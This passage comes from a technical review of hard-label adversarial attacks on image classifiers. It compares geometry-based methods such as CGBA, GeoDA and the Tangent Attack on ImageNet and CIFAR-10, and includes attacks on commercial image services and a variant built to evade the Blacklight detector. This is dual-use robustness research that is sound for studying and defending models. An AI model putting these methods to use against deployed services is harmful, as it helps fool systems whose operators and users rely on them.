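But a straight line from the source cannot reach every point on the parabola. The last point it can reach is where it is tangent to the curve, at a² = 4ph. Substituting this into the condition gives h ≤ p. An exact normal can therefore miss only if the radius of curvature is less than twice the minimal distance, and typical non-targeted boundaries seem to be far flatter than that. When a non-targeted search misses, error in the estimated normal is the more likely cause.

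Targeted boundaries may be curved enough for exact normals to fail. Sun's fitted circles had a radius of about 1.3 at distances between 10 and 40, and the targeted version of CGBA reached a median perturbation of about 4 on the same kind of network. If the minimal distance is also 4, an exact normal leads back to the boundary only from points where *a* is at most 0.5, although a line from the source can reach points up to *a* = 3.2. The comparison is rough because it treats a short fitted arc as part of a parabola.

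*CGBA* works through the borderline case p = h, starting from the tangent point (2h, 2h), which is 2.83h from the source. Searching along the exact normal leads to (−2h, 2h), which is equally far from the source, and the next search would return to (2h, 2h). The semicircle crosses the boundary at (−0.41h, 1.04h), only 1.12h from the source, so its perturbation is 60 percent shorter. For p below h, the search along the normal from the tangent point finds no boundary point, while the semicircle always crosses the boundary somewhere else.

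The semicircle is also better when the boundary bends only slightly. Expanding the parabola's equations for small curvature shows that the semicircle search ends half as far to the side of the nearest point as a search along the exact normal does. The excess distance is proportional to the square of that offset, so it is about a quarter as large for the semicircle.

The same appendix tests both searches on a real network, ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet images. It estimates the normal at the initial boundary point with different numbers of queries, then runs both searches from that point. Both searches improved with more queries, and the semicircular search did much better at every number of queries.

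The comparison is fair because both searches used the same point and the same estimate. If the initial point is 60r away, the formula for a flat boundary predicts an advantage of only 3 percent with 1,000 queries, and a smaller one with more queries. The much larger margin suggests that the boundary is noticeably curved, or that the estimates are much worse than the angle formula predicts. Either would be a reason to prefer the semicircle.

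### Narrow target regions

In a narrow adversarial region, the semicircle leaves through the side, at a point that may still be far from the source, even though the region's tip is much closer.

*CGBA* therefore has a second version, CGBA-H, for strongly curved boundaries. CGBA-H uses the same semicircle only to find an adversarial point. If θ is the angle between the current direction and the estimated normal, it tests the points on the arc at θ/2, θ/4, θ/8 and so on until one is adversarial. It then searches in a straight line from that point towards the source.

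On the parabola with p = h/3, suppose the search starts from the tangent point, which is 2.31h from the source. A search along the exact normal misses the boundary. CGBA's semicircular search reaches the boundary 1.35h from the source. CGBA-H tries 45°, finds an adversarial image, and then searches along the straight line between that image and the source, which brings the distance down to 1.10h. CGBA does better on the flat boundary of the two-dimensional example, where it finds the minimum distance of 3 and CGBA-H stops at 3.08.

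The results mostly follow this pattern. With 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, the median targeted perturbation was 21.8 for CGBA-H and 41.7 for CGBA. In non-targeted attacks, CGBA was slightly ahead, at 1.44 compared with 1.51. With only 1,000 queries, CGBA-H did better in non-targeted attacks as well. The paper attributes this to poor early boundary points, from which the boundary looks more curved. On CIFAR-10, CGBA overtook CGBA-H in targeted attacks once the query budget was large enough. With only ten classes, each target region is probably wider.

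A better starting point also makes curvature less of a problem. For targeted attacks, *CGBA* suggests trying 50 images of the target class instead of one. The attack tests each new direction with a single query at the best distance found so far, and runs a binary search only if that query succeeds. This took about 110 extra queries and shortened the initial perturbation by more than 30, from about 85.

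### The Tangent Attack

Ma and colleagues modified HopSkipJumpAttack by changing the direction of its step off the boundary while keeping the length. Their Tangent Attack steps to the point where a line from the source is tangent to a hemisphere centered at the boundary point, on the adversarial side. They prove that if the boundary is flat, no other point on the hemisphere leads to a shorter perturbation.

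In the two-dimensional example, with the exact normal and a step of length 1, using the tangent point shortens the perturbation from 5 to 4.01, while a step along the normal shortens it to 4.24. The Tangent Attack starts with a large hemisphere and halves its radius until the tangent point is adversarial.

The Tangent Attack and CGBA-H both test points on the same arc and then search straight towards the source. A tangent is perpendicular to the radius at the point of contact, so the Tangent Attack's tangent points lie on CGBA's semicircle whatever the size of the hemisphere. The Tangent Attack halves the radius between tests, while CGBA-H halves the angle.

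If the boundary bends away from the source, the tangent point may lie outside the adversarial region. Shrinking the hemisphere solves this but also shortens the step. The generalized attack replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid that is taller along the normal than it is wide, so the new point lies deeper in the region. With a height of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, the example gives 4.13, so the taller shape does slightly worse on a flat boundary.

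Ma and colleagues used a ratio of 1.1 for ImageNet and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, and tested 1,000 images from each. With 5,000 queries on four ImageNet networks, the hemisphere reduced HopSkipJumpAttack's mean targeted perturbation by 11 to 20 percent. In non-targeted attacks, the change ranged from a 3 percent reduction to a 1 percent increase.

The hemisphere did slightly better than the ellipsoid in targeted attacks on ImageNet and slightly worse in non-targeted ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that the boundary is locally smoother in targeted attacks, but *CGBA*'s slices and Sun's fitted circles show the opposite. The comparison of the two shapes is weak evidence about curvature, because at 5,000 queries their results differed by less than 1 percent in the targeted tests and by about 2 percent at most in the others. The later measurements from the slices and circles are more direct, so they deserve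 more weight.

They attribute the ellipsoid's better results against two adversarially trained networks to a type of overfitting that makes the boundary more curved. This explanation has a similar problem, because both Sun and Paiton's group measured flatter boundaries after adversarial training.

### Fitting the curve during the attack

Sun turned the circle-fitting method for measuring curvature into an attack. After CGBA's semicircle search finds a second boundary point, the attack searches along the curve formed by the nearest point on each possible circle. It starts the next iteration from the boundary point it finds there.

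With the source at (0, 0) and the current boundary point at (1, 0), let the second boundary point lie at angle γ. The nearest point at angle θ is at a distance ϱ that satisfies

(tan γ·cos θ − sin θ)·ϱ² − ϱ·tan γ + sin θ = 0.

If the boundary is flat, the second point is already the nearest one, and the equation gives ϱ = cos γ at θ = γ. In the earlier fitted-circle example, the second point was at (0.5, 0.5), 0.71 away. The nearest point on the circle is 0.62 away, so the extra search shortens the perturbation by a further 13 percent.

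The extra search takes queries, so Sun's attack tries to avoid it where the boundary is nearly flat. It interrupts the semicircle search at 1,000 times the final tolerance and tests one point on the new curve. If that point is adversarial, the attack continues along the curve; otherwise, it returns to the semicircle. A second parameter, α, controls how far the search turns away from the semicircle's result. Sun found that α = 1, the full curve, sometimes led to a local minimum, and recommends 0.75.

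Sun compared the attacks on 100 targeted pairs of ImageNet images and a standard ResNet-50. These are the mean L2 perturbations:

| Queries | CGBA | CGBA-H | Sun, α = 1 | Sun, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 96.9 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| 500 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| 750 | 91.6 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| 1,000 | 89.1 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 62.8 |

The attack beats CGBA-H by less than 2 percent, and the test stops at 1,000 queries, when the perturbations are still large. Sun gives no measure of the variation between images, so the difference could be due to chance. In a CIFAR-10 test, the full curve shortened the perturbation more per iteration than CGBA-H did, which supports the circular model. But that comparison is by iterations rather than queries, so it leaves out the additional queries the extra search uses.

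The choice of plane probably limits all such refinements. They search for the best point within the plane, but if the normal is poorly estimated, even that point is far from the source. The estimated normal also has a large error within the plane, so Sun fits the circle to boundary points rather than relying on the normal's angle.

In *TtBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) mix the current direction with the estimated normal instead of fitting a shape. They use binary search to find the weight at which the boundary is as far away along the mixed direction as along the current one. They then use two thirds of that weight, which they observed to be close to the best choice. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, the attack also checks the curvature to detect when it is stuck in a local minimum.

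### Searching in a latent space

Khine and colleagues move CGBA's search from pixel space to the latent space of an autoencoder. One of the autoencoder's two networks, the encoder, compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called a latent vector, and the other, the decoder, turns a latent vector back into an image. Their attack, LGC, adds noise to latent vectors, estimates a normal in latent space, and searches along a semicircle between the latent vectors of the source and the current boundary point.

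The decoder does not reproduce images perfectly, so for each query the attack decodes both the altered latent vector and the source's own, then adds the difference between the two results to the original image. An unaltered latent vector then gives back the source exactly.

The semicircle guarantees that the change to the image's latent vector never grows from one iteration to the next, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the pixels. Because the decoder is nonlinear, a smaller latent change can still produce a larger pixel change. For the same reason, a flat boundary in pixel space generally becomes curved in the latent space, and a curved one could become flatter.

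Khine and colleagues report no curvature measurements, so the evidence about which space has the flatter boundary is only indirect. They tested both LGC and LGC-H, which is CGBA-H moved into the latent space. In pixel space, the H version is usually better for targeted attacks, apparently because target regions are narrow. In the latent space of the main autoencoder, which is based on VGG16, plain LGC instead had the smaller mean perturbation in every targeted test. On ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, the mean was 12.8 for LGC and 21.6 for LGC-H. This suggests that target regions are less narrow in that latent space.

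However, the result depended on the autoencoder. When the autoencoder was based on ResNet-50 and the attacks were tested on a vision transformer, LGC-H had the better mean and LGC the better median at every budget. Khine and colleagues describe that latent space as highly nonlinear. Any flattening of the boundary by a latent space depends on the particular autoencoder.

Their comparison with pixel-space attacks is hard to interpret for some networks. On ResNet-50 with 10,000 targeted queries, they report a median perturbation of 50.9 for CGBA-H, while *CGBA* reports 9.5 for the same architecture and budget. The comparison on the vision transformer is more trustworthy because the two papers report similar medians for CGBA-H, 8.5 and 8.8. On that network, LGC's median was 5.6 in targeted attacks, smaller than CGBA-H's, but 2.9 in non-targeted attacks, about twice CGBA's 1.4.

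The targeted version may also need more than labels. If the encoded starting image does not belong to the target class, the attack adjusts the image's latent vector by gradient descent on a classification loss. That requires class scores and gradients, which a hard-label attacker could get only from a different model.

The advantage in targeted attacks may come from the size of the latent vector rather than from a flatter boundary. The vector has far fewer dimensions than the image, so the same number of queries estimates the normal more accurately. Khine and colleagues argue that adding differences between decoded images doubles the number of available dimensions. But their theorem gives only an upper limit, and it counts the differences between all pairs of latent vectors. In an attack on one image, one vector in each pair always belongs to the source image, so the perturbations have no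 more dimensions than the latent space.

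## How the attacks compare in tests

Most published tests of these attacks come from researchers proposing one of them. The usual measure is the median L2 norm of the perturbation over a set of images. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an L2 norm of 1.5 corresponds to a typical change of about one brightness level out of 255.

### GeoDA's own test

Rahmati and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 350 ImageNet images and found these medians:

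| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA, full space | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, subspace | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

GeoDA produced the smallest perturbations at every budget, even without the subspace. Its full-space perturbations were 19 percent smaller than HopSkipJumpAttack's at 1,000 queries, 16 percent smaller at 5,000 and 43 percent smaller at 20,000. The paper's text describes a different trend, in which GeoDA's advantage is largest when queries are few and shrinks as the budget grows. A 2023 test agrees more with the text than with the table.

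qFool's median falls surprisingly fast. On a flat boundary, four times as many queries would at best halve the perturbation, but qFool's shrank by a factor of 6.7 between 5,000 and 20,000 queries. GeoDA's full-space perturbation was less than half as large as qFool's at 5,000 queries and only 5 percent smaller at 20,000. The two attacks share the same estimator and the same search, so the gap at 5,000 probably comes from how they divide the queries and choose the noise.

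The table in the paper also lists two white-box attacks, DeepFool at 0.026 and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which takes thousands of gradient steps, at 0.034. Both figures appear to be squared distances, because they equal 150,528 times the mean squared errors that Liu and colleagues reported for these attacks. The L2 norms are therefore about 0.16 and 0.18, and GeoDA's best result is about 6 times DeepFool's, rather than the 39 times found by comparing the table's figures directly. The match also suggests that the white-box figures come from qFool's test on 50 images, not GeoDA's test on 350.

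An appendix table also repeats the full-space medians of 11.76, 3.35 and 1.06 but lists them under 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. If those headings were right, GeoDA would need about half as many queries to reach the same medians. The headings are probably a copying mistake, because the sparse attack's test used the same three budgets. The appendix also gives medians of 17.91, 6.38 and 1.87 for ResNet-101, which are 1.5 to 1.9 times those for ResNet-50. GeoDA's results on the two networks differed by at most 8 percent in the 2023 test, so the ResNet-101 figures may actually come from the smaller budgets.

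### What a flat boundary would give

With the corrected figure for DeepFool, we can compare GeoDA's full-space results with the angle formula. The comparison assumes that the minimal distance r is 0.16 and that each result depends only on the queries in the last iteration. The table also shows the prediction for a boundary that bends away from the source image with a radius of 1,300r, the value suggested by the 2016 random-subspace experiment.

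| Budget | Queries in last iteration | Flat boundary | Radius of 1,300r | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 384 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 20,000 | 5,860 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The prediction that assumes a flat boundary is very close to the measured value at 20,000 queries but only a third of it at 1,000. Curvature explains part of the difference. However, the figure of 6.5 is unreliable because 384 queries are barely enough for the search to reach this boundary.

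The agreement at 20,000 queries may be partly luck. DeepFool does not always find the shortest perturbation, and a smaller r would lower every prediction. If GeoDA pooled the estimates from all its iterations, the flat predictions would fall to 2.5, 1.1 and 0.6. A formula for a single image also may not hold for the median over many images.

### The 2023 re-run

*CGBA* repeats the comparison with newer attacks and 1,000 images per network. It includes SurFree, which searches along semicircles in random directions without estimating a normal, and the Triangle Attack, which chooses its moves from the geometry of a triangle. These are the medians for non-targeted attacks on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT):

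| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 5,000 | ResNet-50, 20,000 | ViT, 1,000 | ViT, 5,000 | ViT, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 26.41 | 5.87 | 2.74 |
| GeoDA, subspace | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | 15.39 | 5.84 | 3.38 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 | 8.86 | 6.24 | 5.65 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | 14.96 | 4.11 | 1.61 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 10.62 | 1.83 | 0.78 |
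| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 8.35 | 1.86 | 0.83 |

GeoDA was well ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack at 1,000 queries, slightly ahead at 5,000 and behind at 20,000. HopSkipJumpAttack overtook it between 5,000 and 10,000 queries on both of these networks and on VGG-16 and ResNet-101.

HopSkipJumpAttack's medians on ResNet-50 are within 8 percent of those in the original GeoDA test, so the images and the network were probably similar enough to compare the results. GeoDA's subspace result also agrees at 1,000 queries, but it is 41 percent larger than in the original test at 5,000 queries and more than twice as large at 20,000.

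Neither curvature nor the subspace convincingly explains why two tests of the same attack on the same architecture disagree. In a separate test on 100 images, CGBA used a subspace of 2,352 dimensions, less than half as many as GeoDA's, and reached a median of 1.05 after 10,000 queries. GeoDA's median in the main test was 2.71. With about 1,000 dimensions, CGBA reached 1.41.

The timing of GeoDA's iterations could explain a little of the gap. If the testers took all the medians from one long run per image, they measured the distances at 5,000 and 20,000 queries just before GeoDA finished its tenth and fourteenth iterations. But one iteration changes the distance by at most about 19 percent. Pooling would help most at small budgets, where the two tests agree. Because the gap grows with the budget, it seems more likely to come from an error that more queries do not remove, such as an unsuitable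 noise scale or a boundary search that stops too early. This is a guess, because *CGBA* lists the noise scale for its own attacks but only the subspace for GeoDA.

The testers had an interest in the outcome, since they were proposing a rival attack, CGBA, and could choose its settings. But two of them had also created GeoDA, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood it. CGBA also kept its lead at 5,000 and 10,000 queries when its subspace was poorly chosen. With 84,672 dimensions, more than half of the full space, it reached 2.07 and 1.19, while HopSkipJumpAttack in full space had medians of 3.76 and 2.49 in the main test. At 1,000 queries, though, this version of CGBA did worse than SurFree, with 10.49 compared with 8.44.

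GeoDA estimates the boundary's normal but searches in a straight line, while SurFree searches along a semicircle without using the normal. By 5,000 queries, SurFree was ahead of GeoDA on all four networks. At larger budgets, a search that never increases the perturbation seems to help more than estimating the normal, though the two attacks also used different subspaces. CGBA, which combines the semicircular search with a normal estimate, did better than either.

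CGBA took just over 2,500 queries to bring the perturbation below 2.5, one of the success limits in *CGBA*, for half of the ResNet-50 images. SurFree took between 5,000 and 7,500, HopSkipJumpAttack about 10,000, and GeoDA between 10,000 and 15,000. Reducing the perturbation further below 2.5 has less practical value. CGBA's median of 0.59 at 20,000 queries corresponds to a typical change of 0.4 brightness levels, so a service that accepts only whole levels would round much of it away.

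One summary figure in the re-run understates GeoDA's performance. *CGBA* also reports the area under each curve of median perturbation against queries, where a smaller area means faster progress. GeoDA's area is smaller than HopSkipJumpAttack's on VGG-16, ResNet-101 and the vision transformer. On ResNet-50, the paper gives 129,362 for GeoDA and 86,531 for HopSkipJumpAttack, but GeoDA's medians there are nearly the same as on ResNet-101, where its area is 79,915. GeoDA's ResNet-50 area should therefore be about 78,000, which would make its area the smaller of the two on all four networks.

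### CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained network

GeoDA did far worse on CIFAR-10, where every attack sampled its noise from the full space. On a version of ResNet-18, its median after 20,000 queries was 1.12, compared with 0.14 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 0.135 for CGBA. On a 40-layer wide residual network, the median was 1.16 for GeoDA and 0.12 for both other attacks.

These small images should suit GeoDA, because it has to estimate only 3,072 coordinates. If the minimal distance is 0.135, GeoDA would find a perturbation of about 0.18 on a flat boundary with the 5,860 queries of its last iteration. The measured median is six times as large.

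Curvature is an unlikely cause. The estimated normal would be only about 42° from the true one, and a search at that angle misses a boundary that bends away only if the boundary's average radius of curvature is below about 1.6 times the minimal distance, or 0.22. Sun's circles for targeted CIFAR-10 attacks had a radius of about 1.9 times the distance, even though the boundaries in targeted attacks are usually more curved. However, Sun measured them farther from the source image, at distances between 1 and 2.

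A setting carried over from ImageNet seems more likely. For example, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's default search gap of 0.1 is small beside an ImageNet perturbation of 8 but nearly as large as the whole minimal perturbation on CIFAR-10. There is no evidence that the testers used that library's version of GeoDA, but the example shows how a default that is harmless on ImageNet can cause serious errors on smaller images. HopSkipJumpAttack sets its search tolerance based on the current distance, so it adapts automatically. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence against GeoDA's geometry, but it is a reason to adjust the attack's settings before using it.

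The testers also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 using 200 images, and reported the results only as curves. CGBA and CGBA-H did much better than the other attacks in the non-targeted test. *CGBA* suggests that adversarial training flattens the boundary and that an attack guided by the normal best exploits this. Later curvature measurements agree that adversarial training flattens the boundary. But GeoDA's straight search depends more on flatness, so a flatter boundary should help GeoDA at least as much, and flatness cannot be the only reason for CGBA's lead.

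### Targeted attacks

GeoDA has no targeted version, and the 2023 test does not include qFool's. The test compared CGBA-H mainly with HopSkipJumpAttack, the Tangent Attack and AHA, which uses the average of its past queries to choose new random samples. On ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries, the median was 21.8 for CGBA-H, 23.0 for AHA, 31.9 for the Tangent Attack and 34.6 for HopSkipJumpAttack. After 20,000 queries, it was 4.0 for CGBA-H and about 8 for each of the other three.

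At 1,000 queries, CGBA-H and AHA produced perturbations of almost the same size, 56.0 and 56.6. Perturbations that large typically change brightness by about 37 levels, so neither attack is useful with so few queries.

### Independent evidence

Mahmood and Rathbun had no attack of their own to promote in this group, but their 2021 survey only collects published figures. They argue that success rates are comparable only when the tests use the same conditions. A test may require a wrong label, limit the queries, limit the perturbation's size, or combine these. By their classification, the GeoDA and qFool papers set only a query limit and report the median perturbation size, which makes their results hard to compare with tests that count successes.

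The survey quotes success rates from the SurFree paper. On ResNet-18, with 500 queries and an L2 limit of 30, SurFree succeeded on 90 percent of images, GeoDA on 79 percent and HopSkipJumpAttack on 56 percent. Tests by three groups of authors, two of which share members, therefore show GeoDA's early lead over HopSkipJumpAttack. The limit is loose, since a norm of 30 means changing a typical pixel value by about 20 brightness levels. The survey labels these attacks as targeted, apparently by mistake.

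Its table also lists perturbation size limits of 0.001 alongside limits of 30, all labeled as L2 norms. An L2 norm of 0.001 would be 160 times smaller than DeepFool's typical perturbation on ResNet-50, so the 0.001 limits are almost certainly mean squared errors. For an image of 150,528 values, a mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 12. The attacks listed at 0.001 may therefore have met a fairly ordinary limit, even though the table makes it look far stricter than the others.

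### Where the attacks stand in 2026

Recent work on non-targeted attacks with very few queries favours methods that never estimate a normal. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which proposes the sign-searching DPAttack, compares several attacks on 200 images per network. GeoDA and qFool are not among them. The table shows the share of ImageNet images that each attack fooled on ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05:

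| Attack | Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Normal | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| TtBA | Normal | 7.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | Sign search | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | Sign search | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | Sign search | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The 2026 test's figures for HopSkipJumpAttack conflict with those from GeoDA's own test. There, HopSkipJumpAttack's median L-infinity distance on ResNet-50 was 0.031 after 5,000 queries, so it got more than half of the images below 0.05, compared with 21 percent in the 2026 test. RayS's paper, as quoted by Mahmood and Rathbun, reports 19.9 percent, close to the 2026 figure. The tests probably ran the attack differently, so its exact rank is uncertain.

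The gap was also large on a CLIP model, which is trained to match images with text. After 1,000 queries with the same limit, DPAttack had fooled the model on 78.5 percent of images, ADBA on 61 percent and TtBA on 32.5 percent. TtBA needed 30,000 queries to reach 89.5 percent.

The 2026 study also tested attacks on commercial services, but only DPAttack and ADBA. One version of DPAttack succeeded on every test image sent to Google's service, with a median of 21 queries. In 2019, qFool had needed hundreds of queries or more on the same service. But qFool's perturbations were much smaller, with typical changes of 2.2 and 0.4 brightness levels, while the L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows every value to change by almost 13 levels.

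Query counts also don't measure how easily an operator can detect an attack. The same study tested Blacklight, a defence that looks for unusually similar queries. Blacklight detected HopSkipJumpAttack and the other existing attacks in 95 to 100 percent of cases, but never detected a version of DPAttack with random noise added to its queries. This comparison favoured DPAttack, because the study had modified its own attack specifically to avoid the defence.

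CGBA and CGBA-H have the strongest detailed results for non-targeted attacks among methods that try to minimize the L2 perturbation. These results cover budgets from 1,000 to 20,000 queries on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that DPAttack also beats them under L2 limits. That comparison measures how often each attack finds a perturbation below a limit, so it doesn't show which attack reaches the smallest perturbation with a large budget.

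For targeted L2 attacks, the best method depends on the network and the number of queries allowed. Sun's attack slightly outperforms CGBA-H on ResNet-50 at up to 1,000 queries, and the latent-space attack of Khine and colleagues beats CGBA-H on a vision transformer at 10,000. Like qFool, all of these L2 attacks estimate a normal to the decision boundary from the labels of noise-perturbed images, but none relies on searching in a straight line along that normal.
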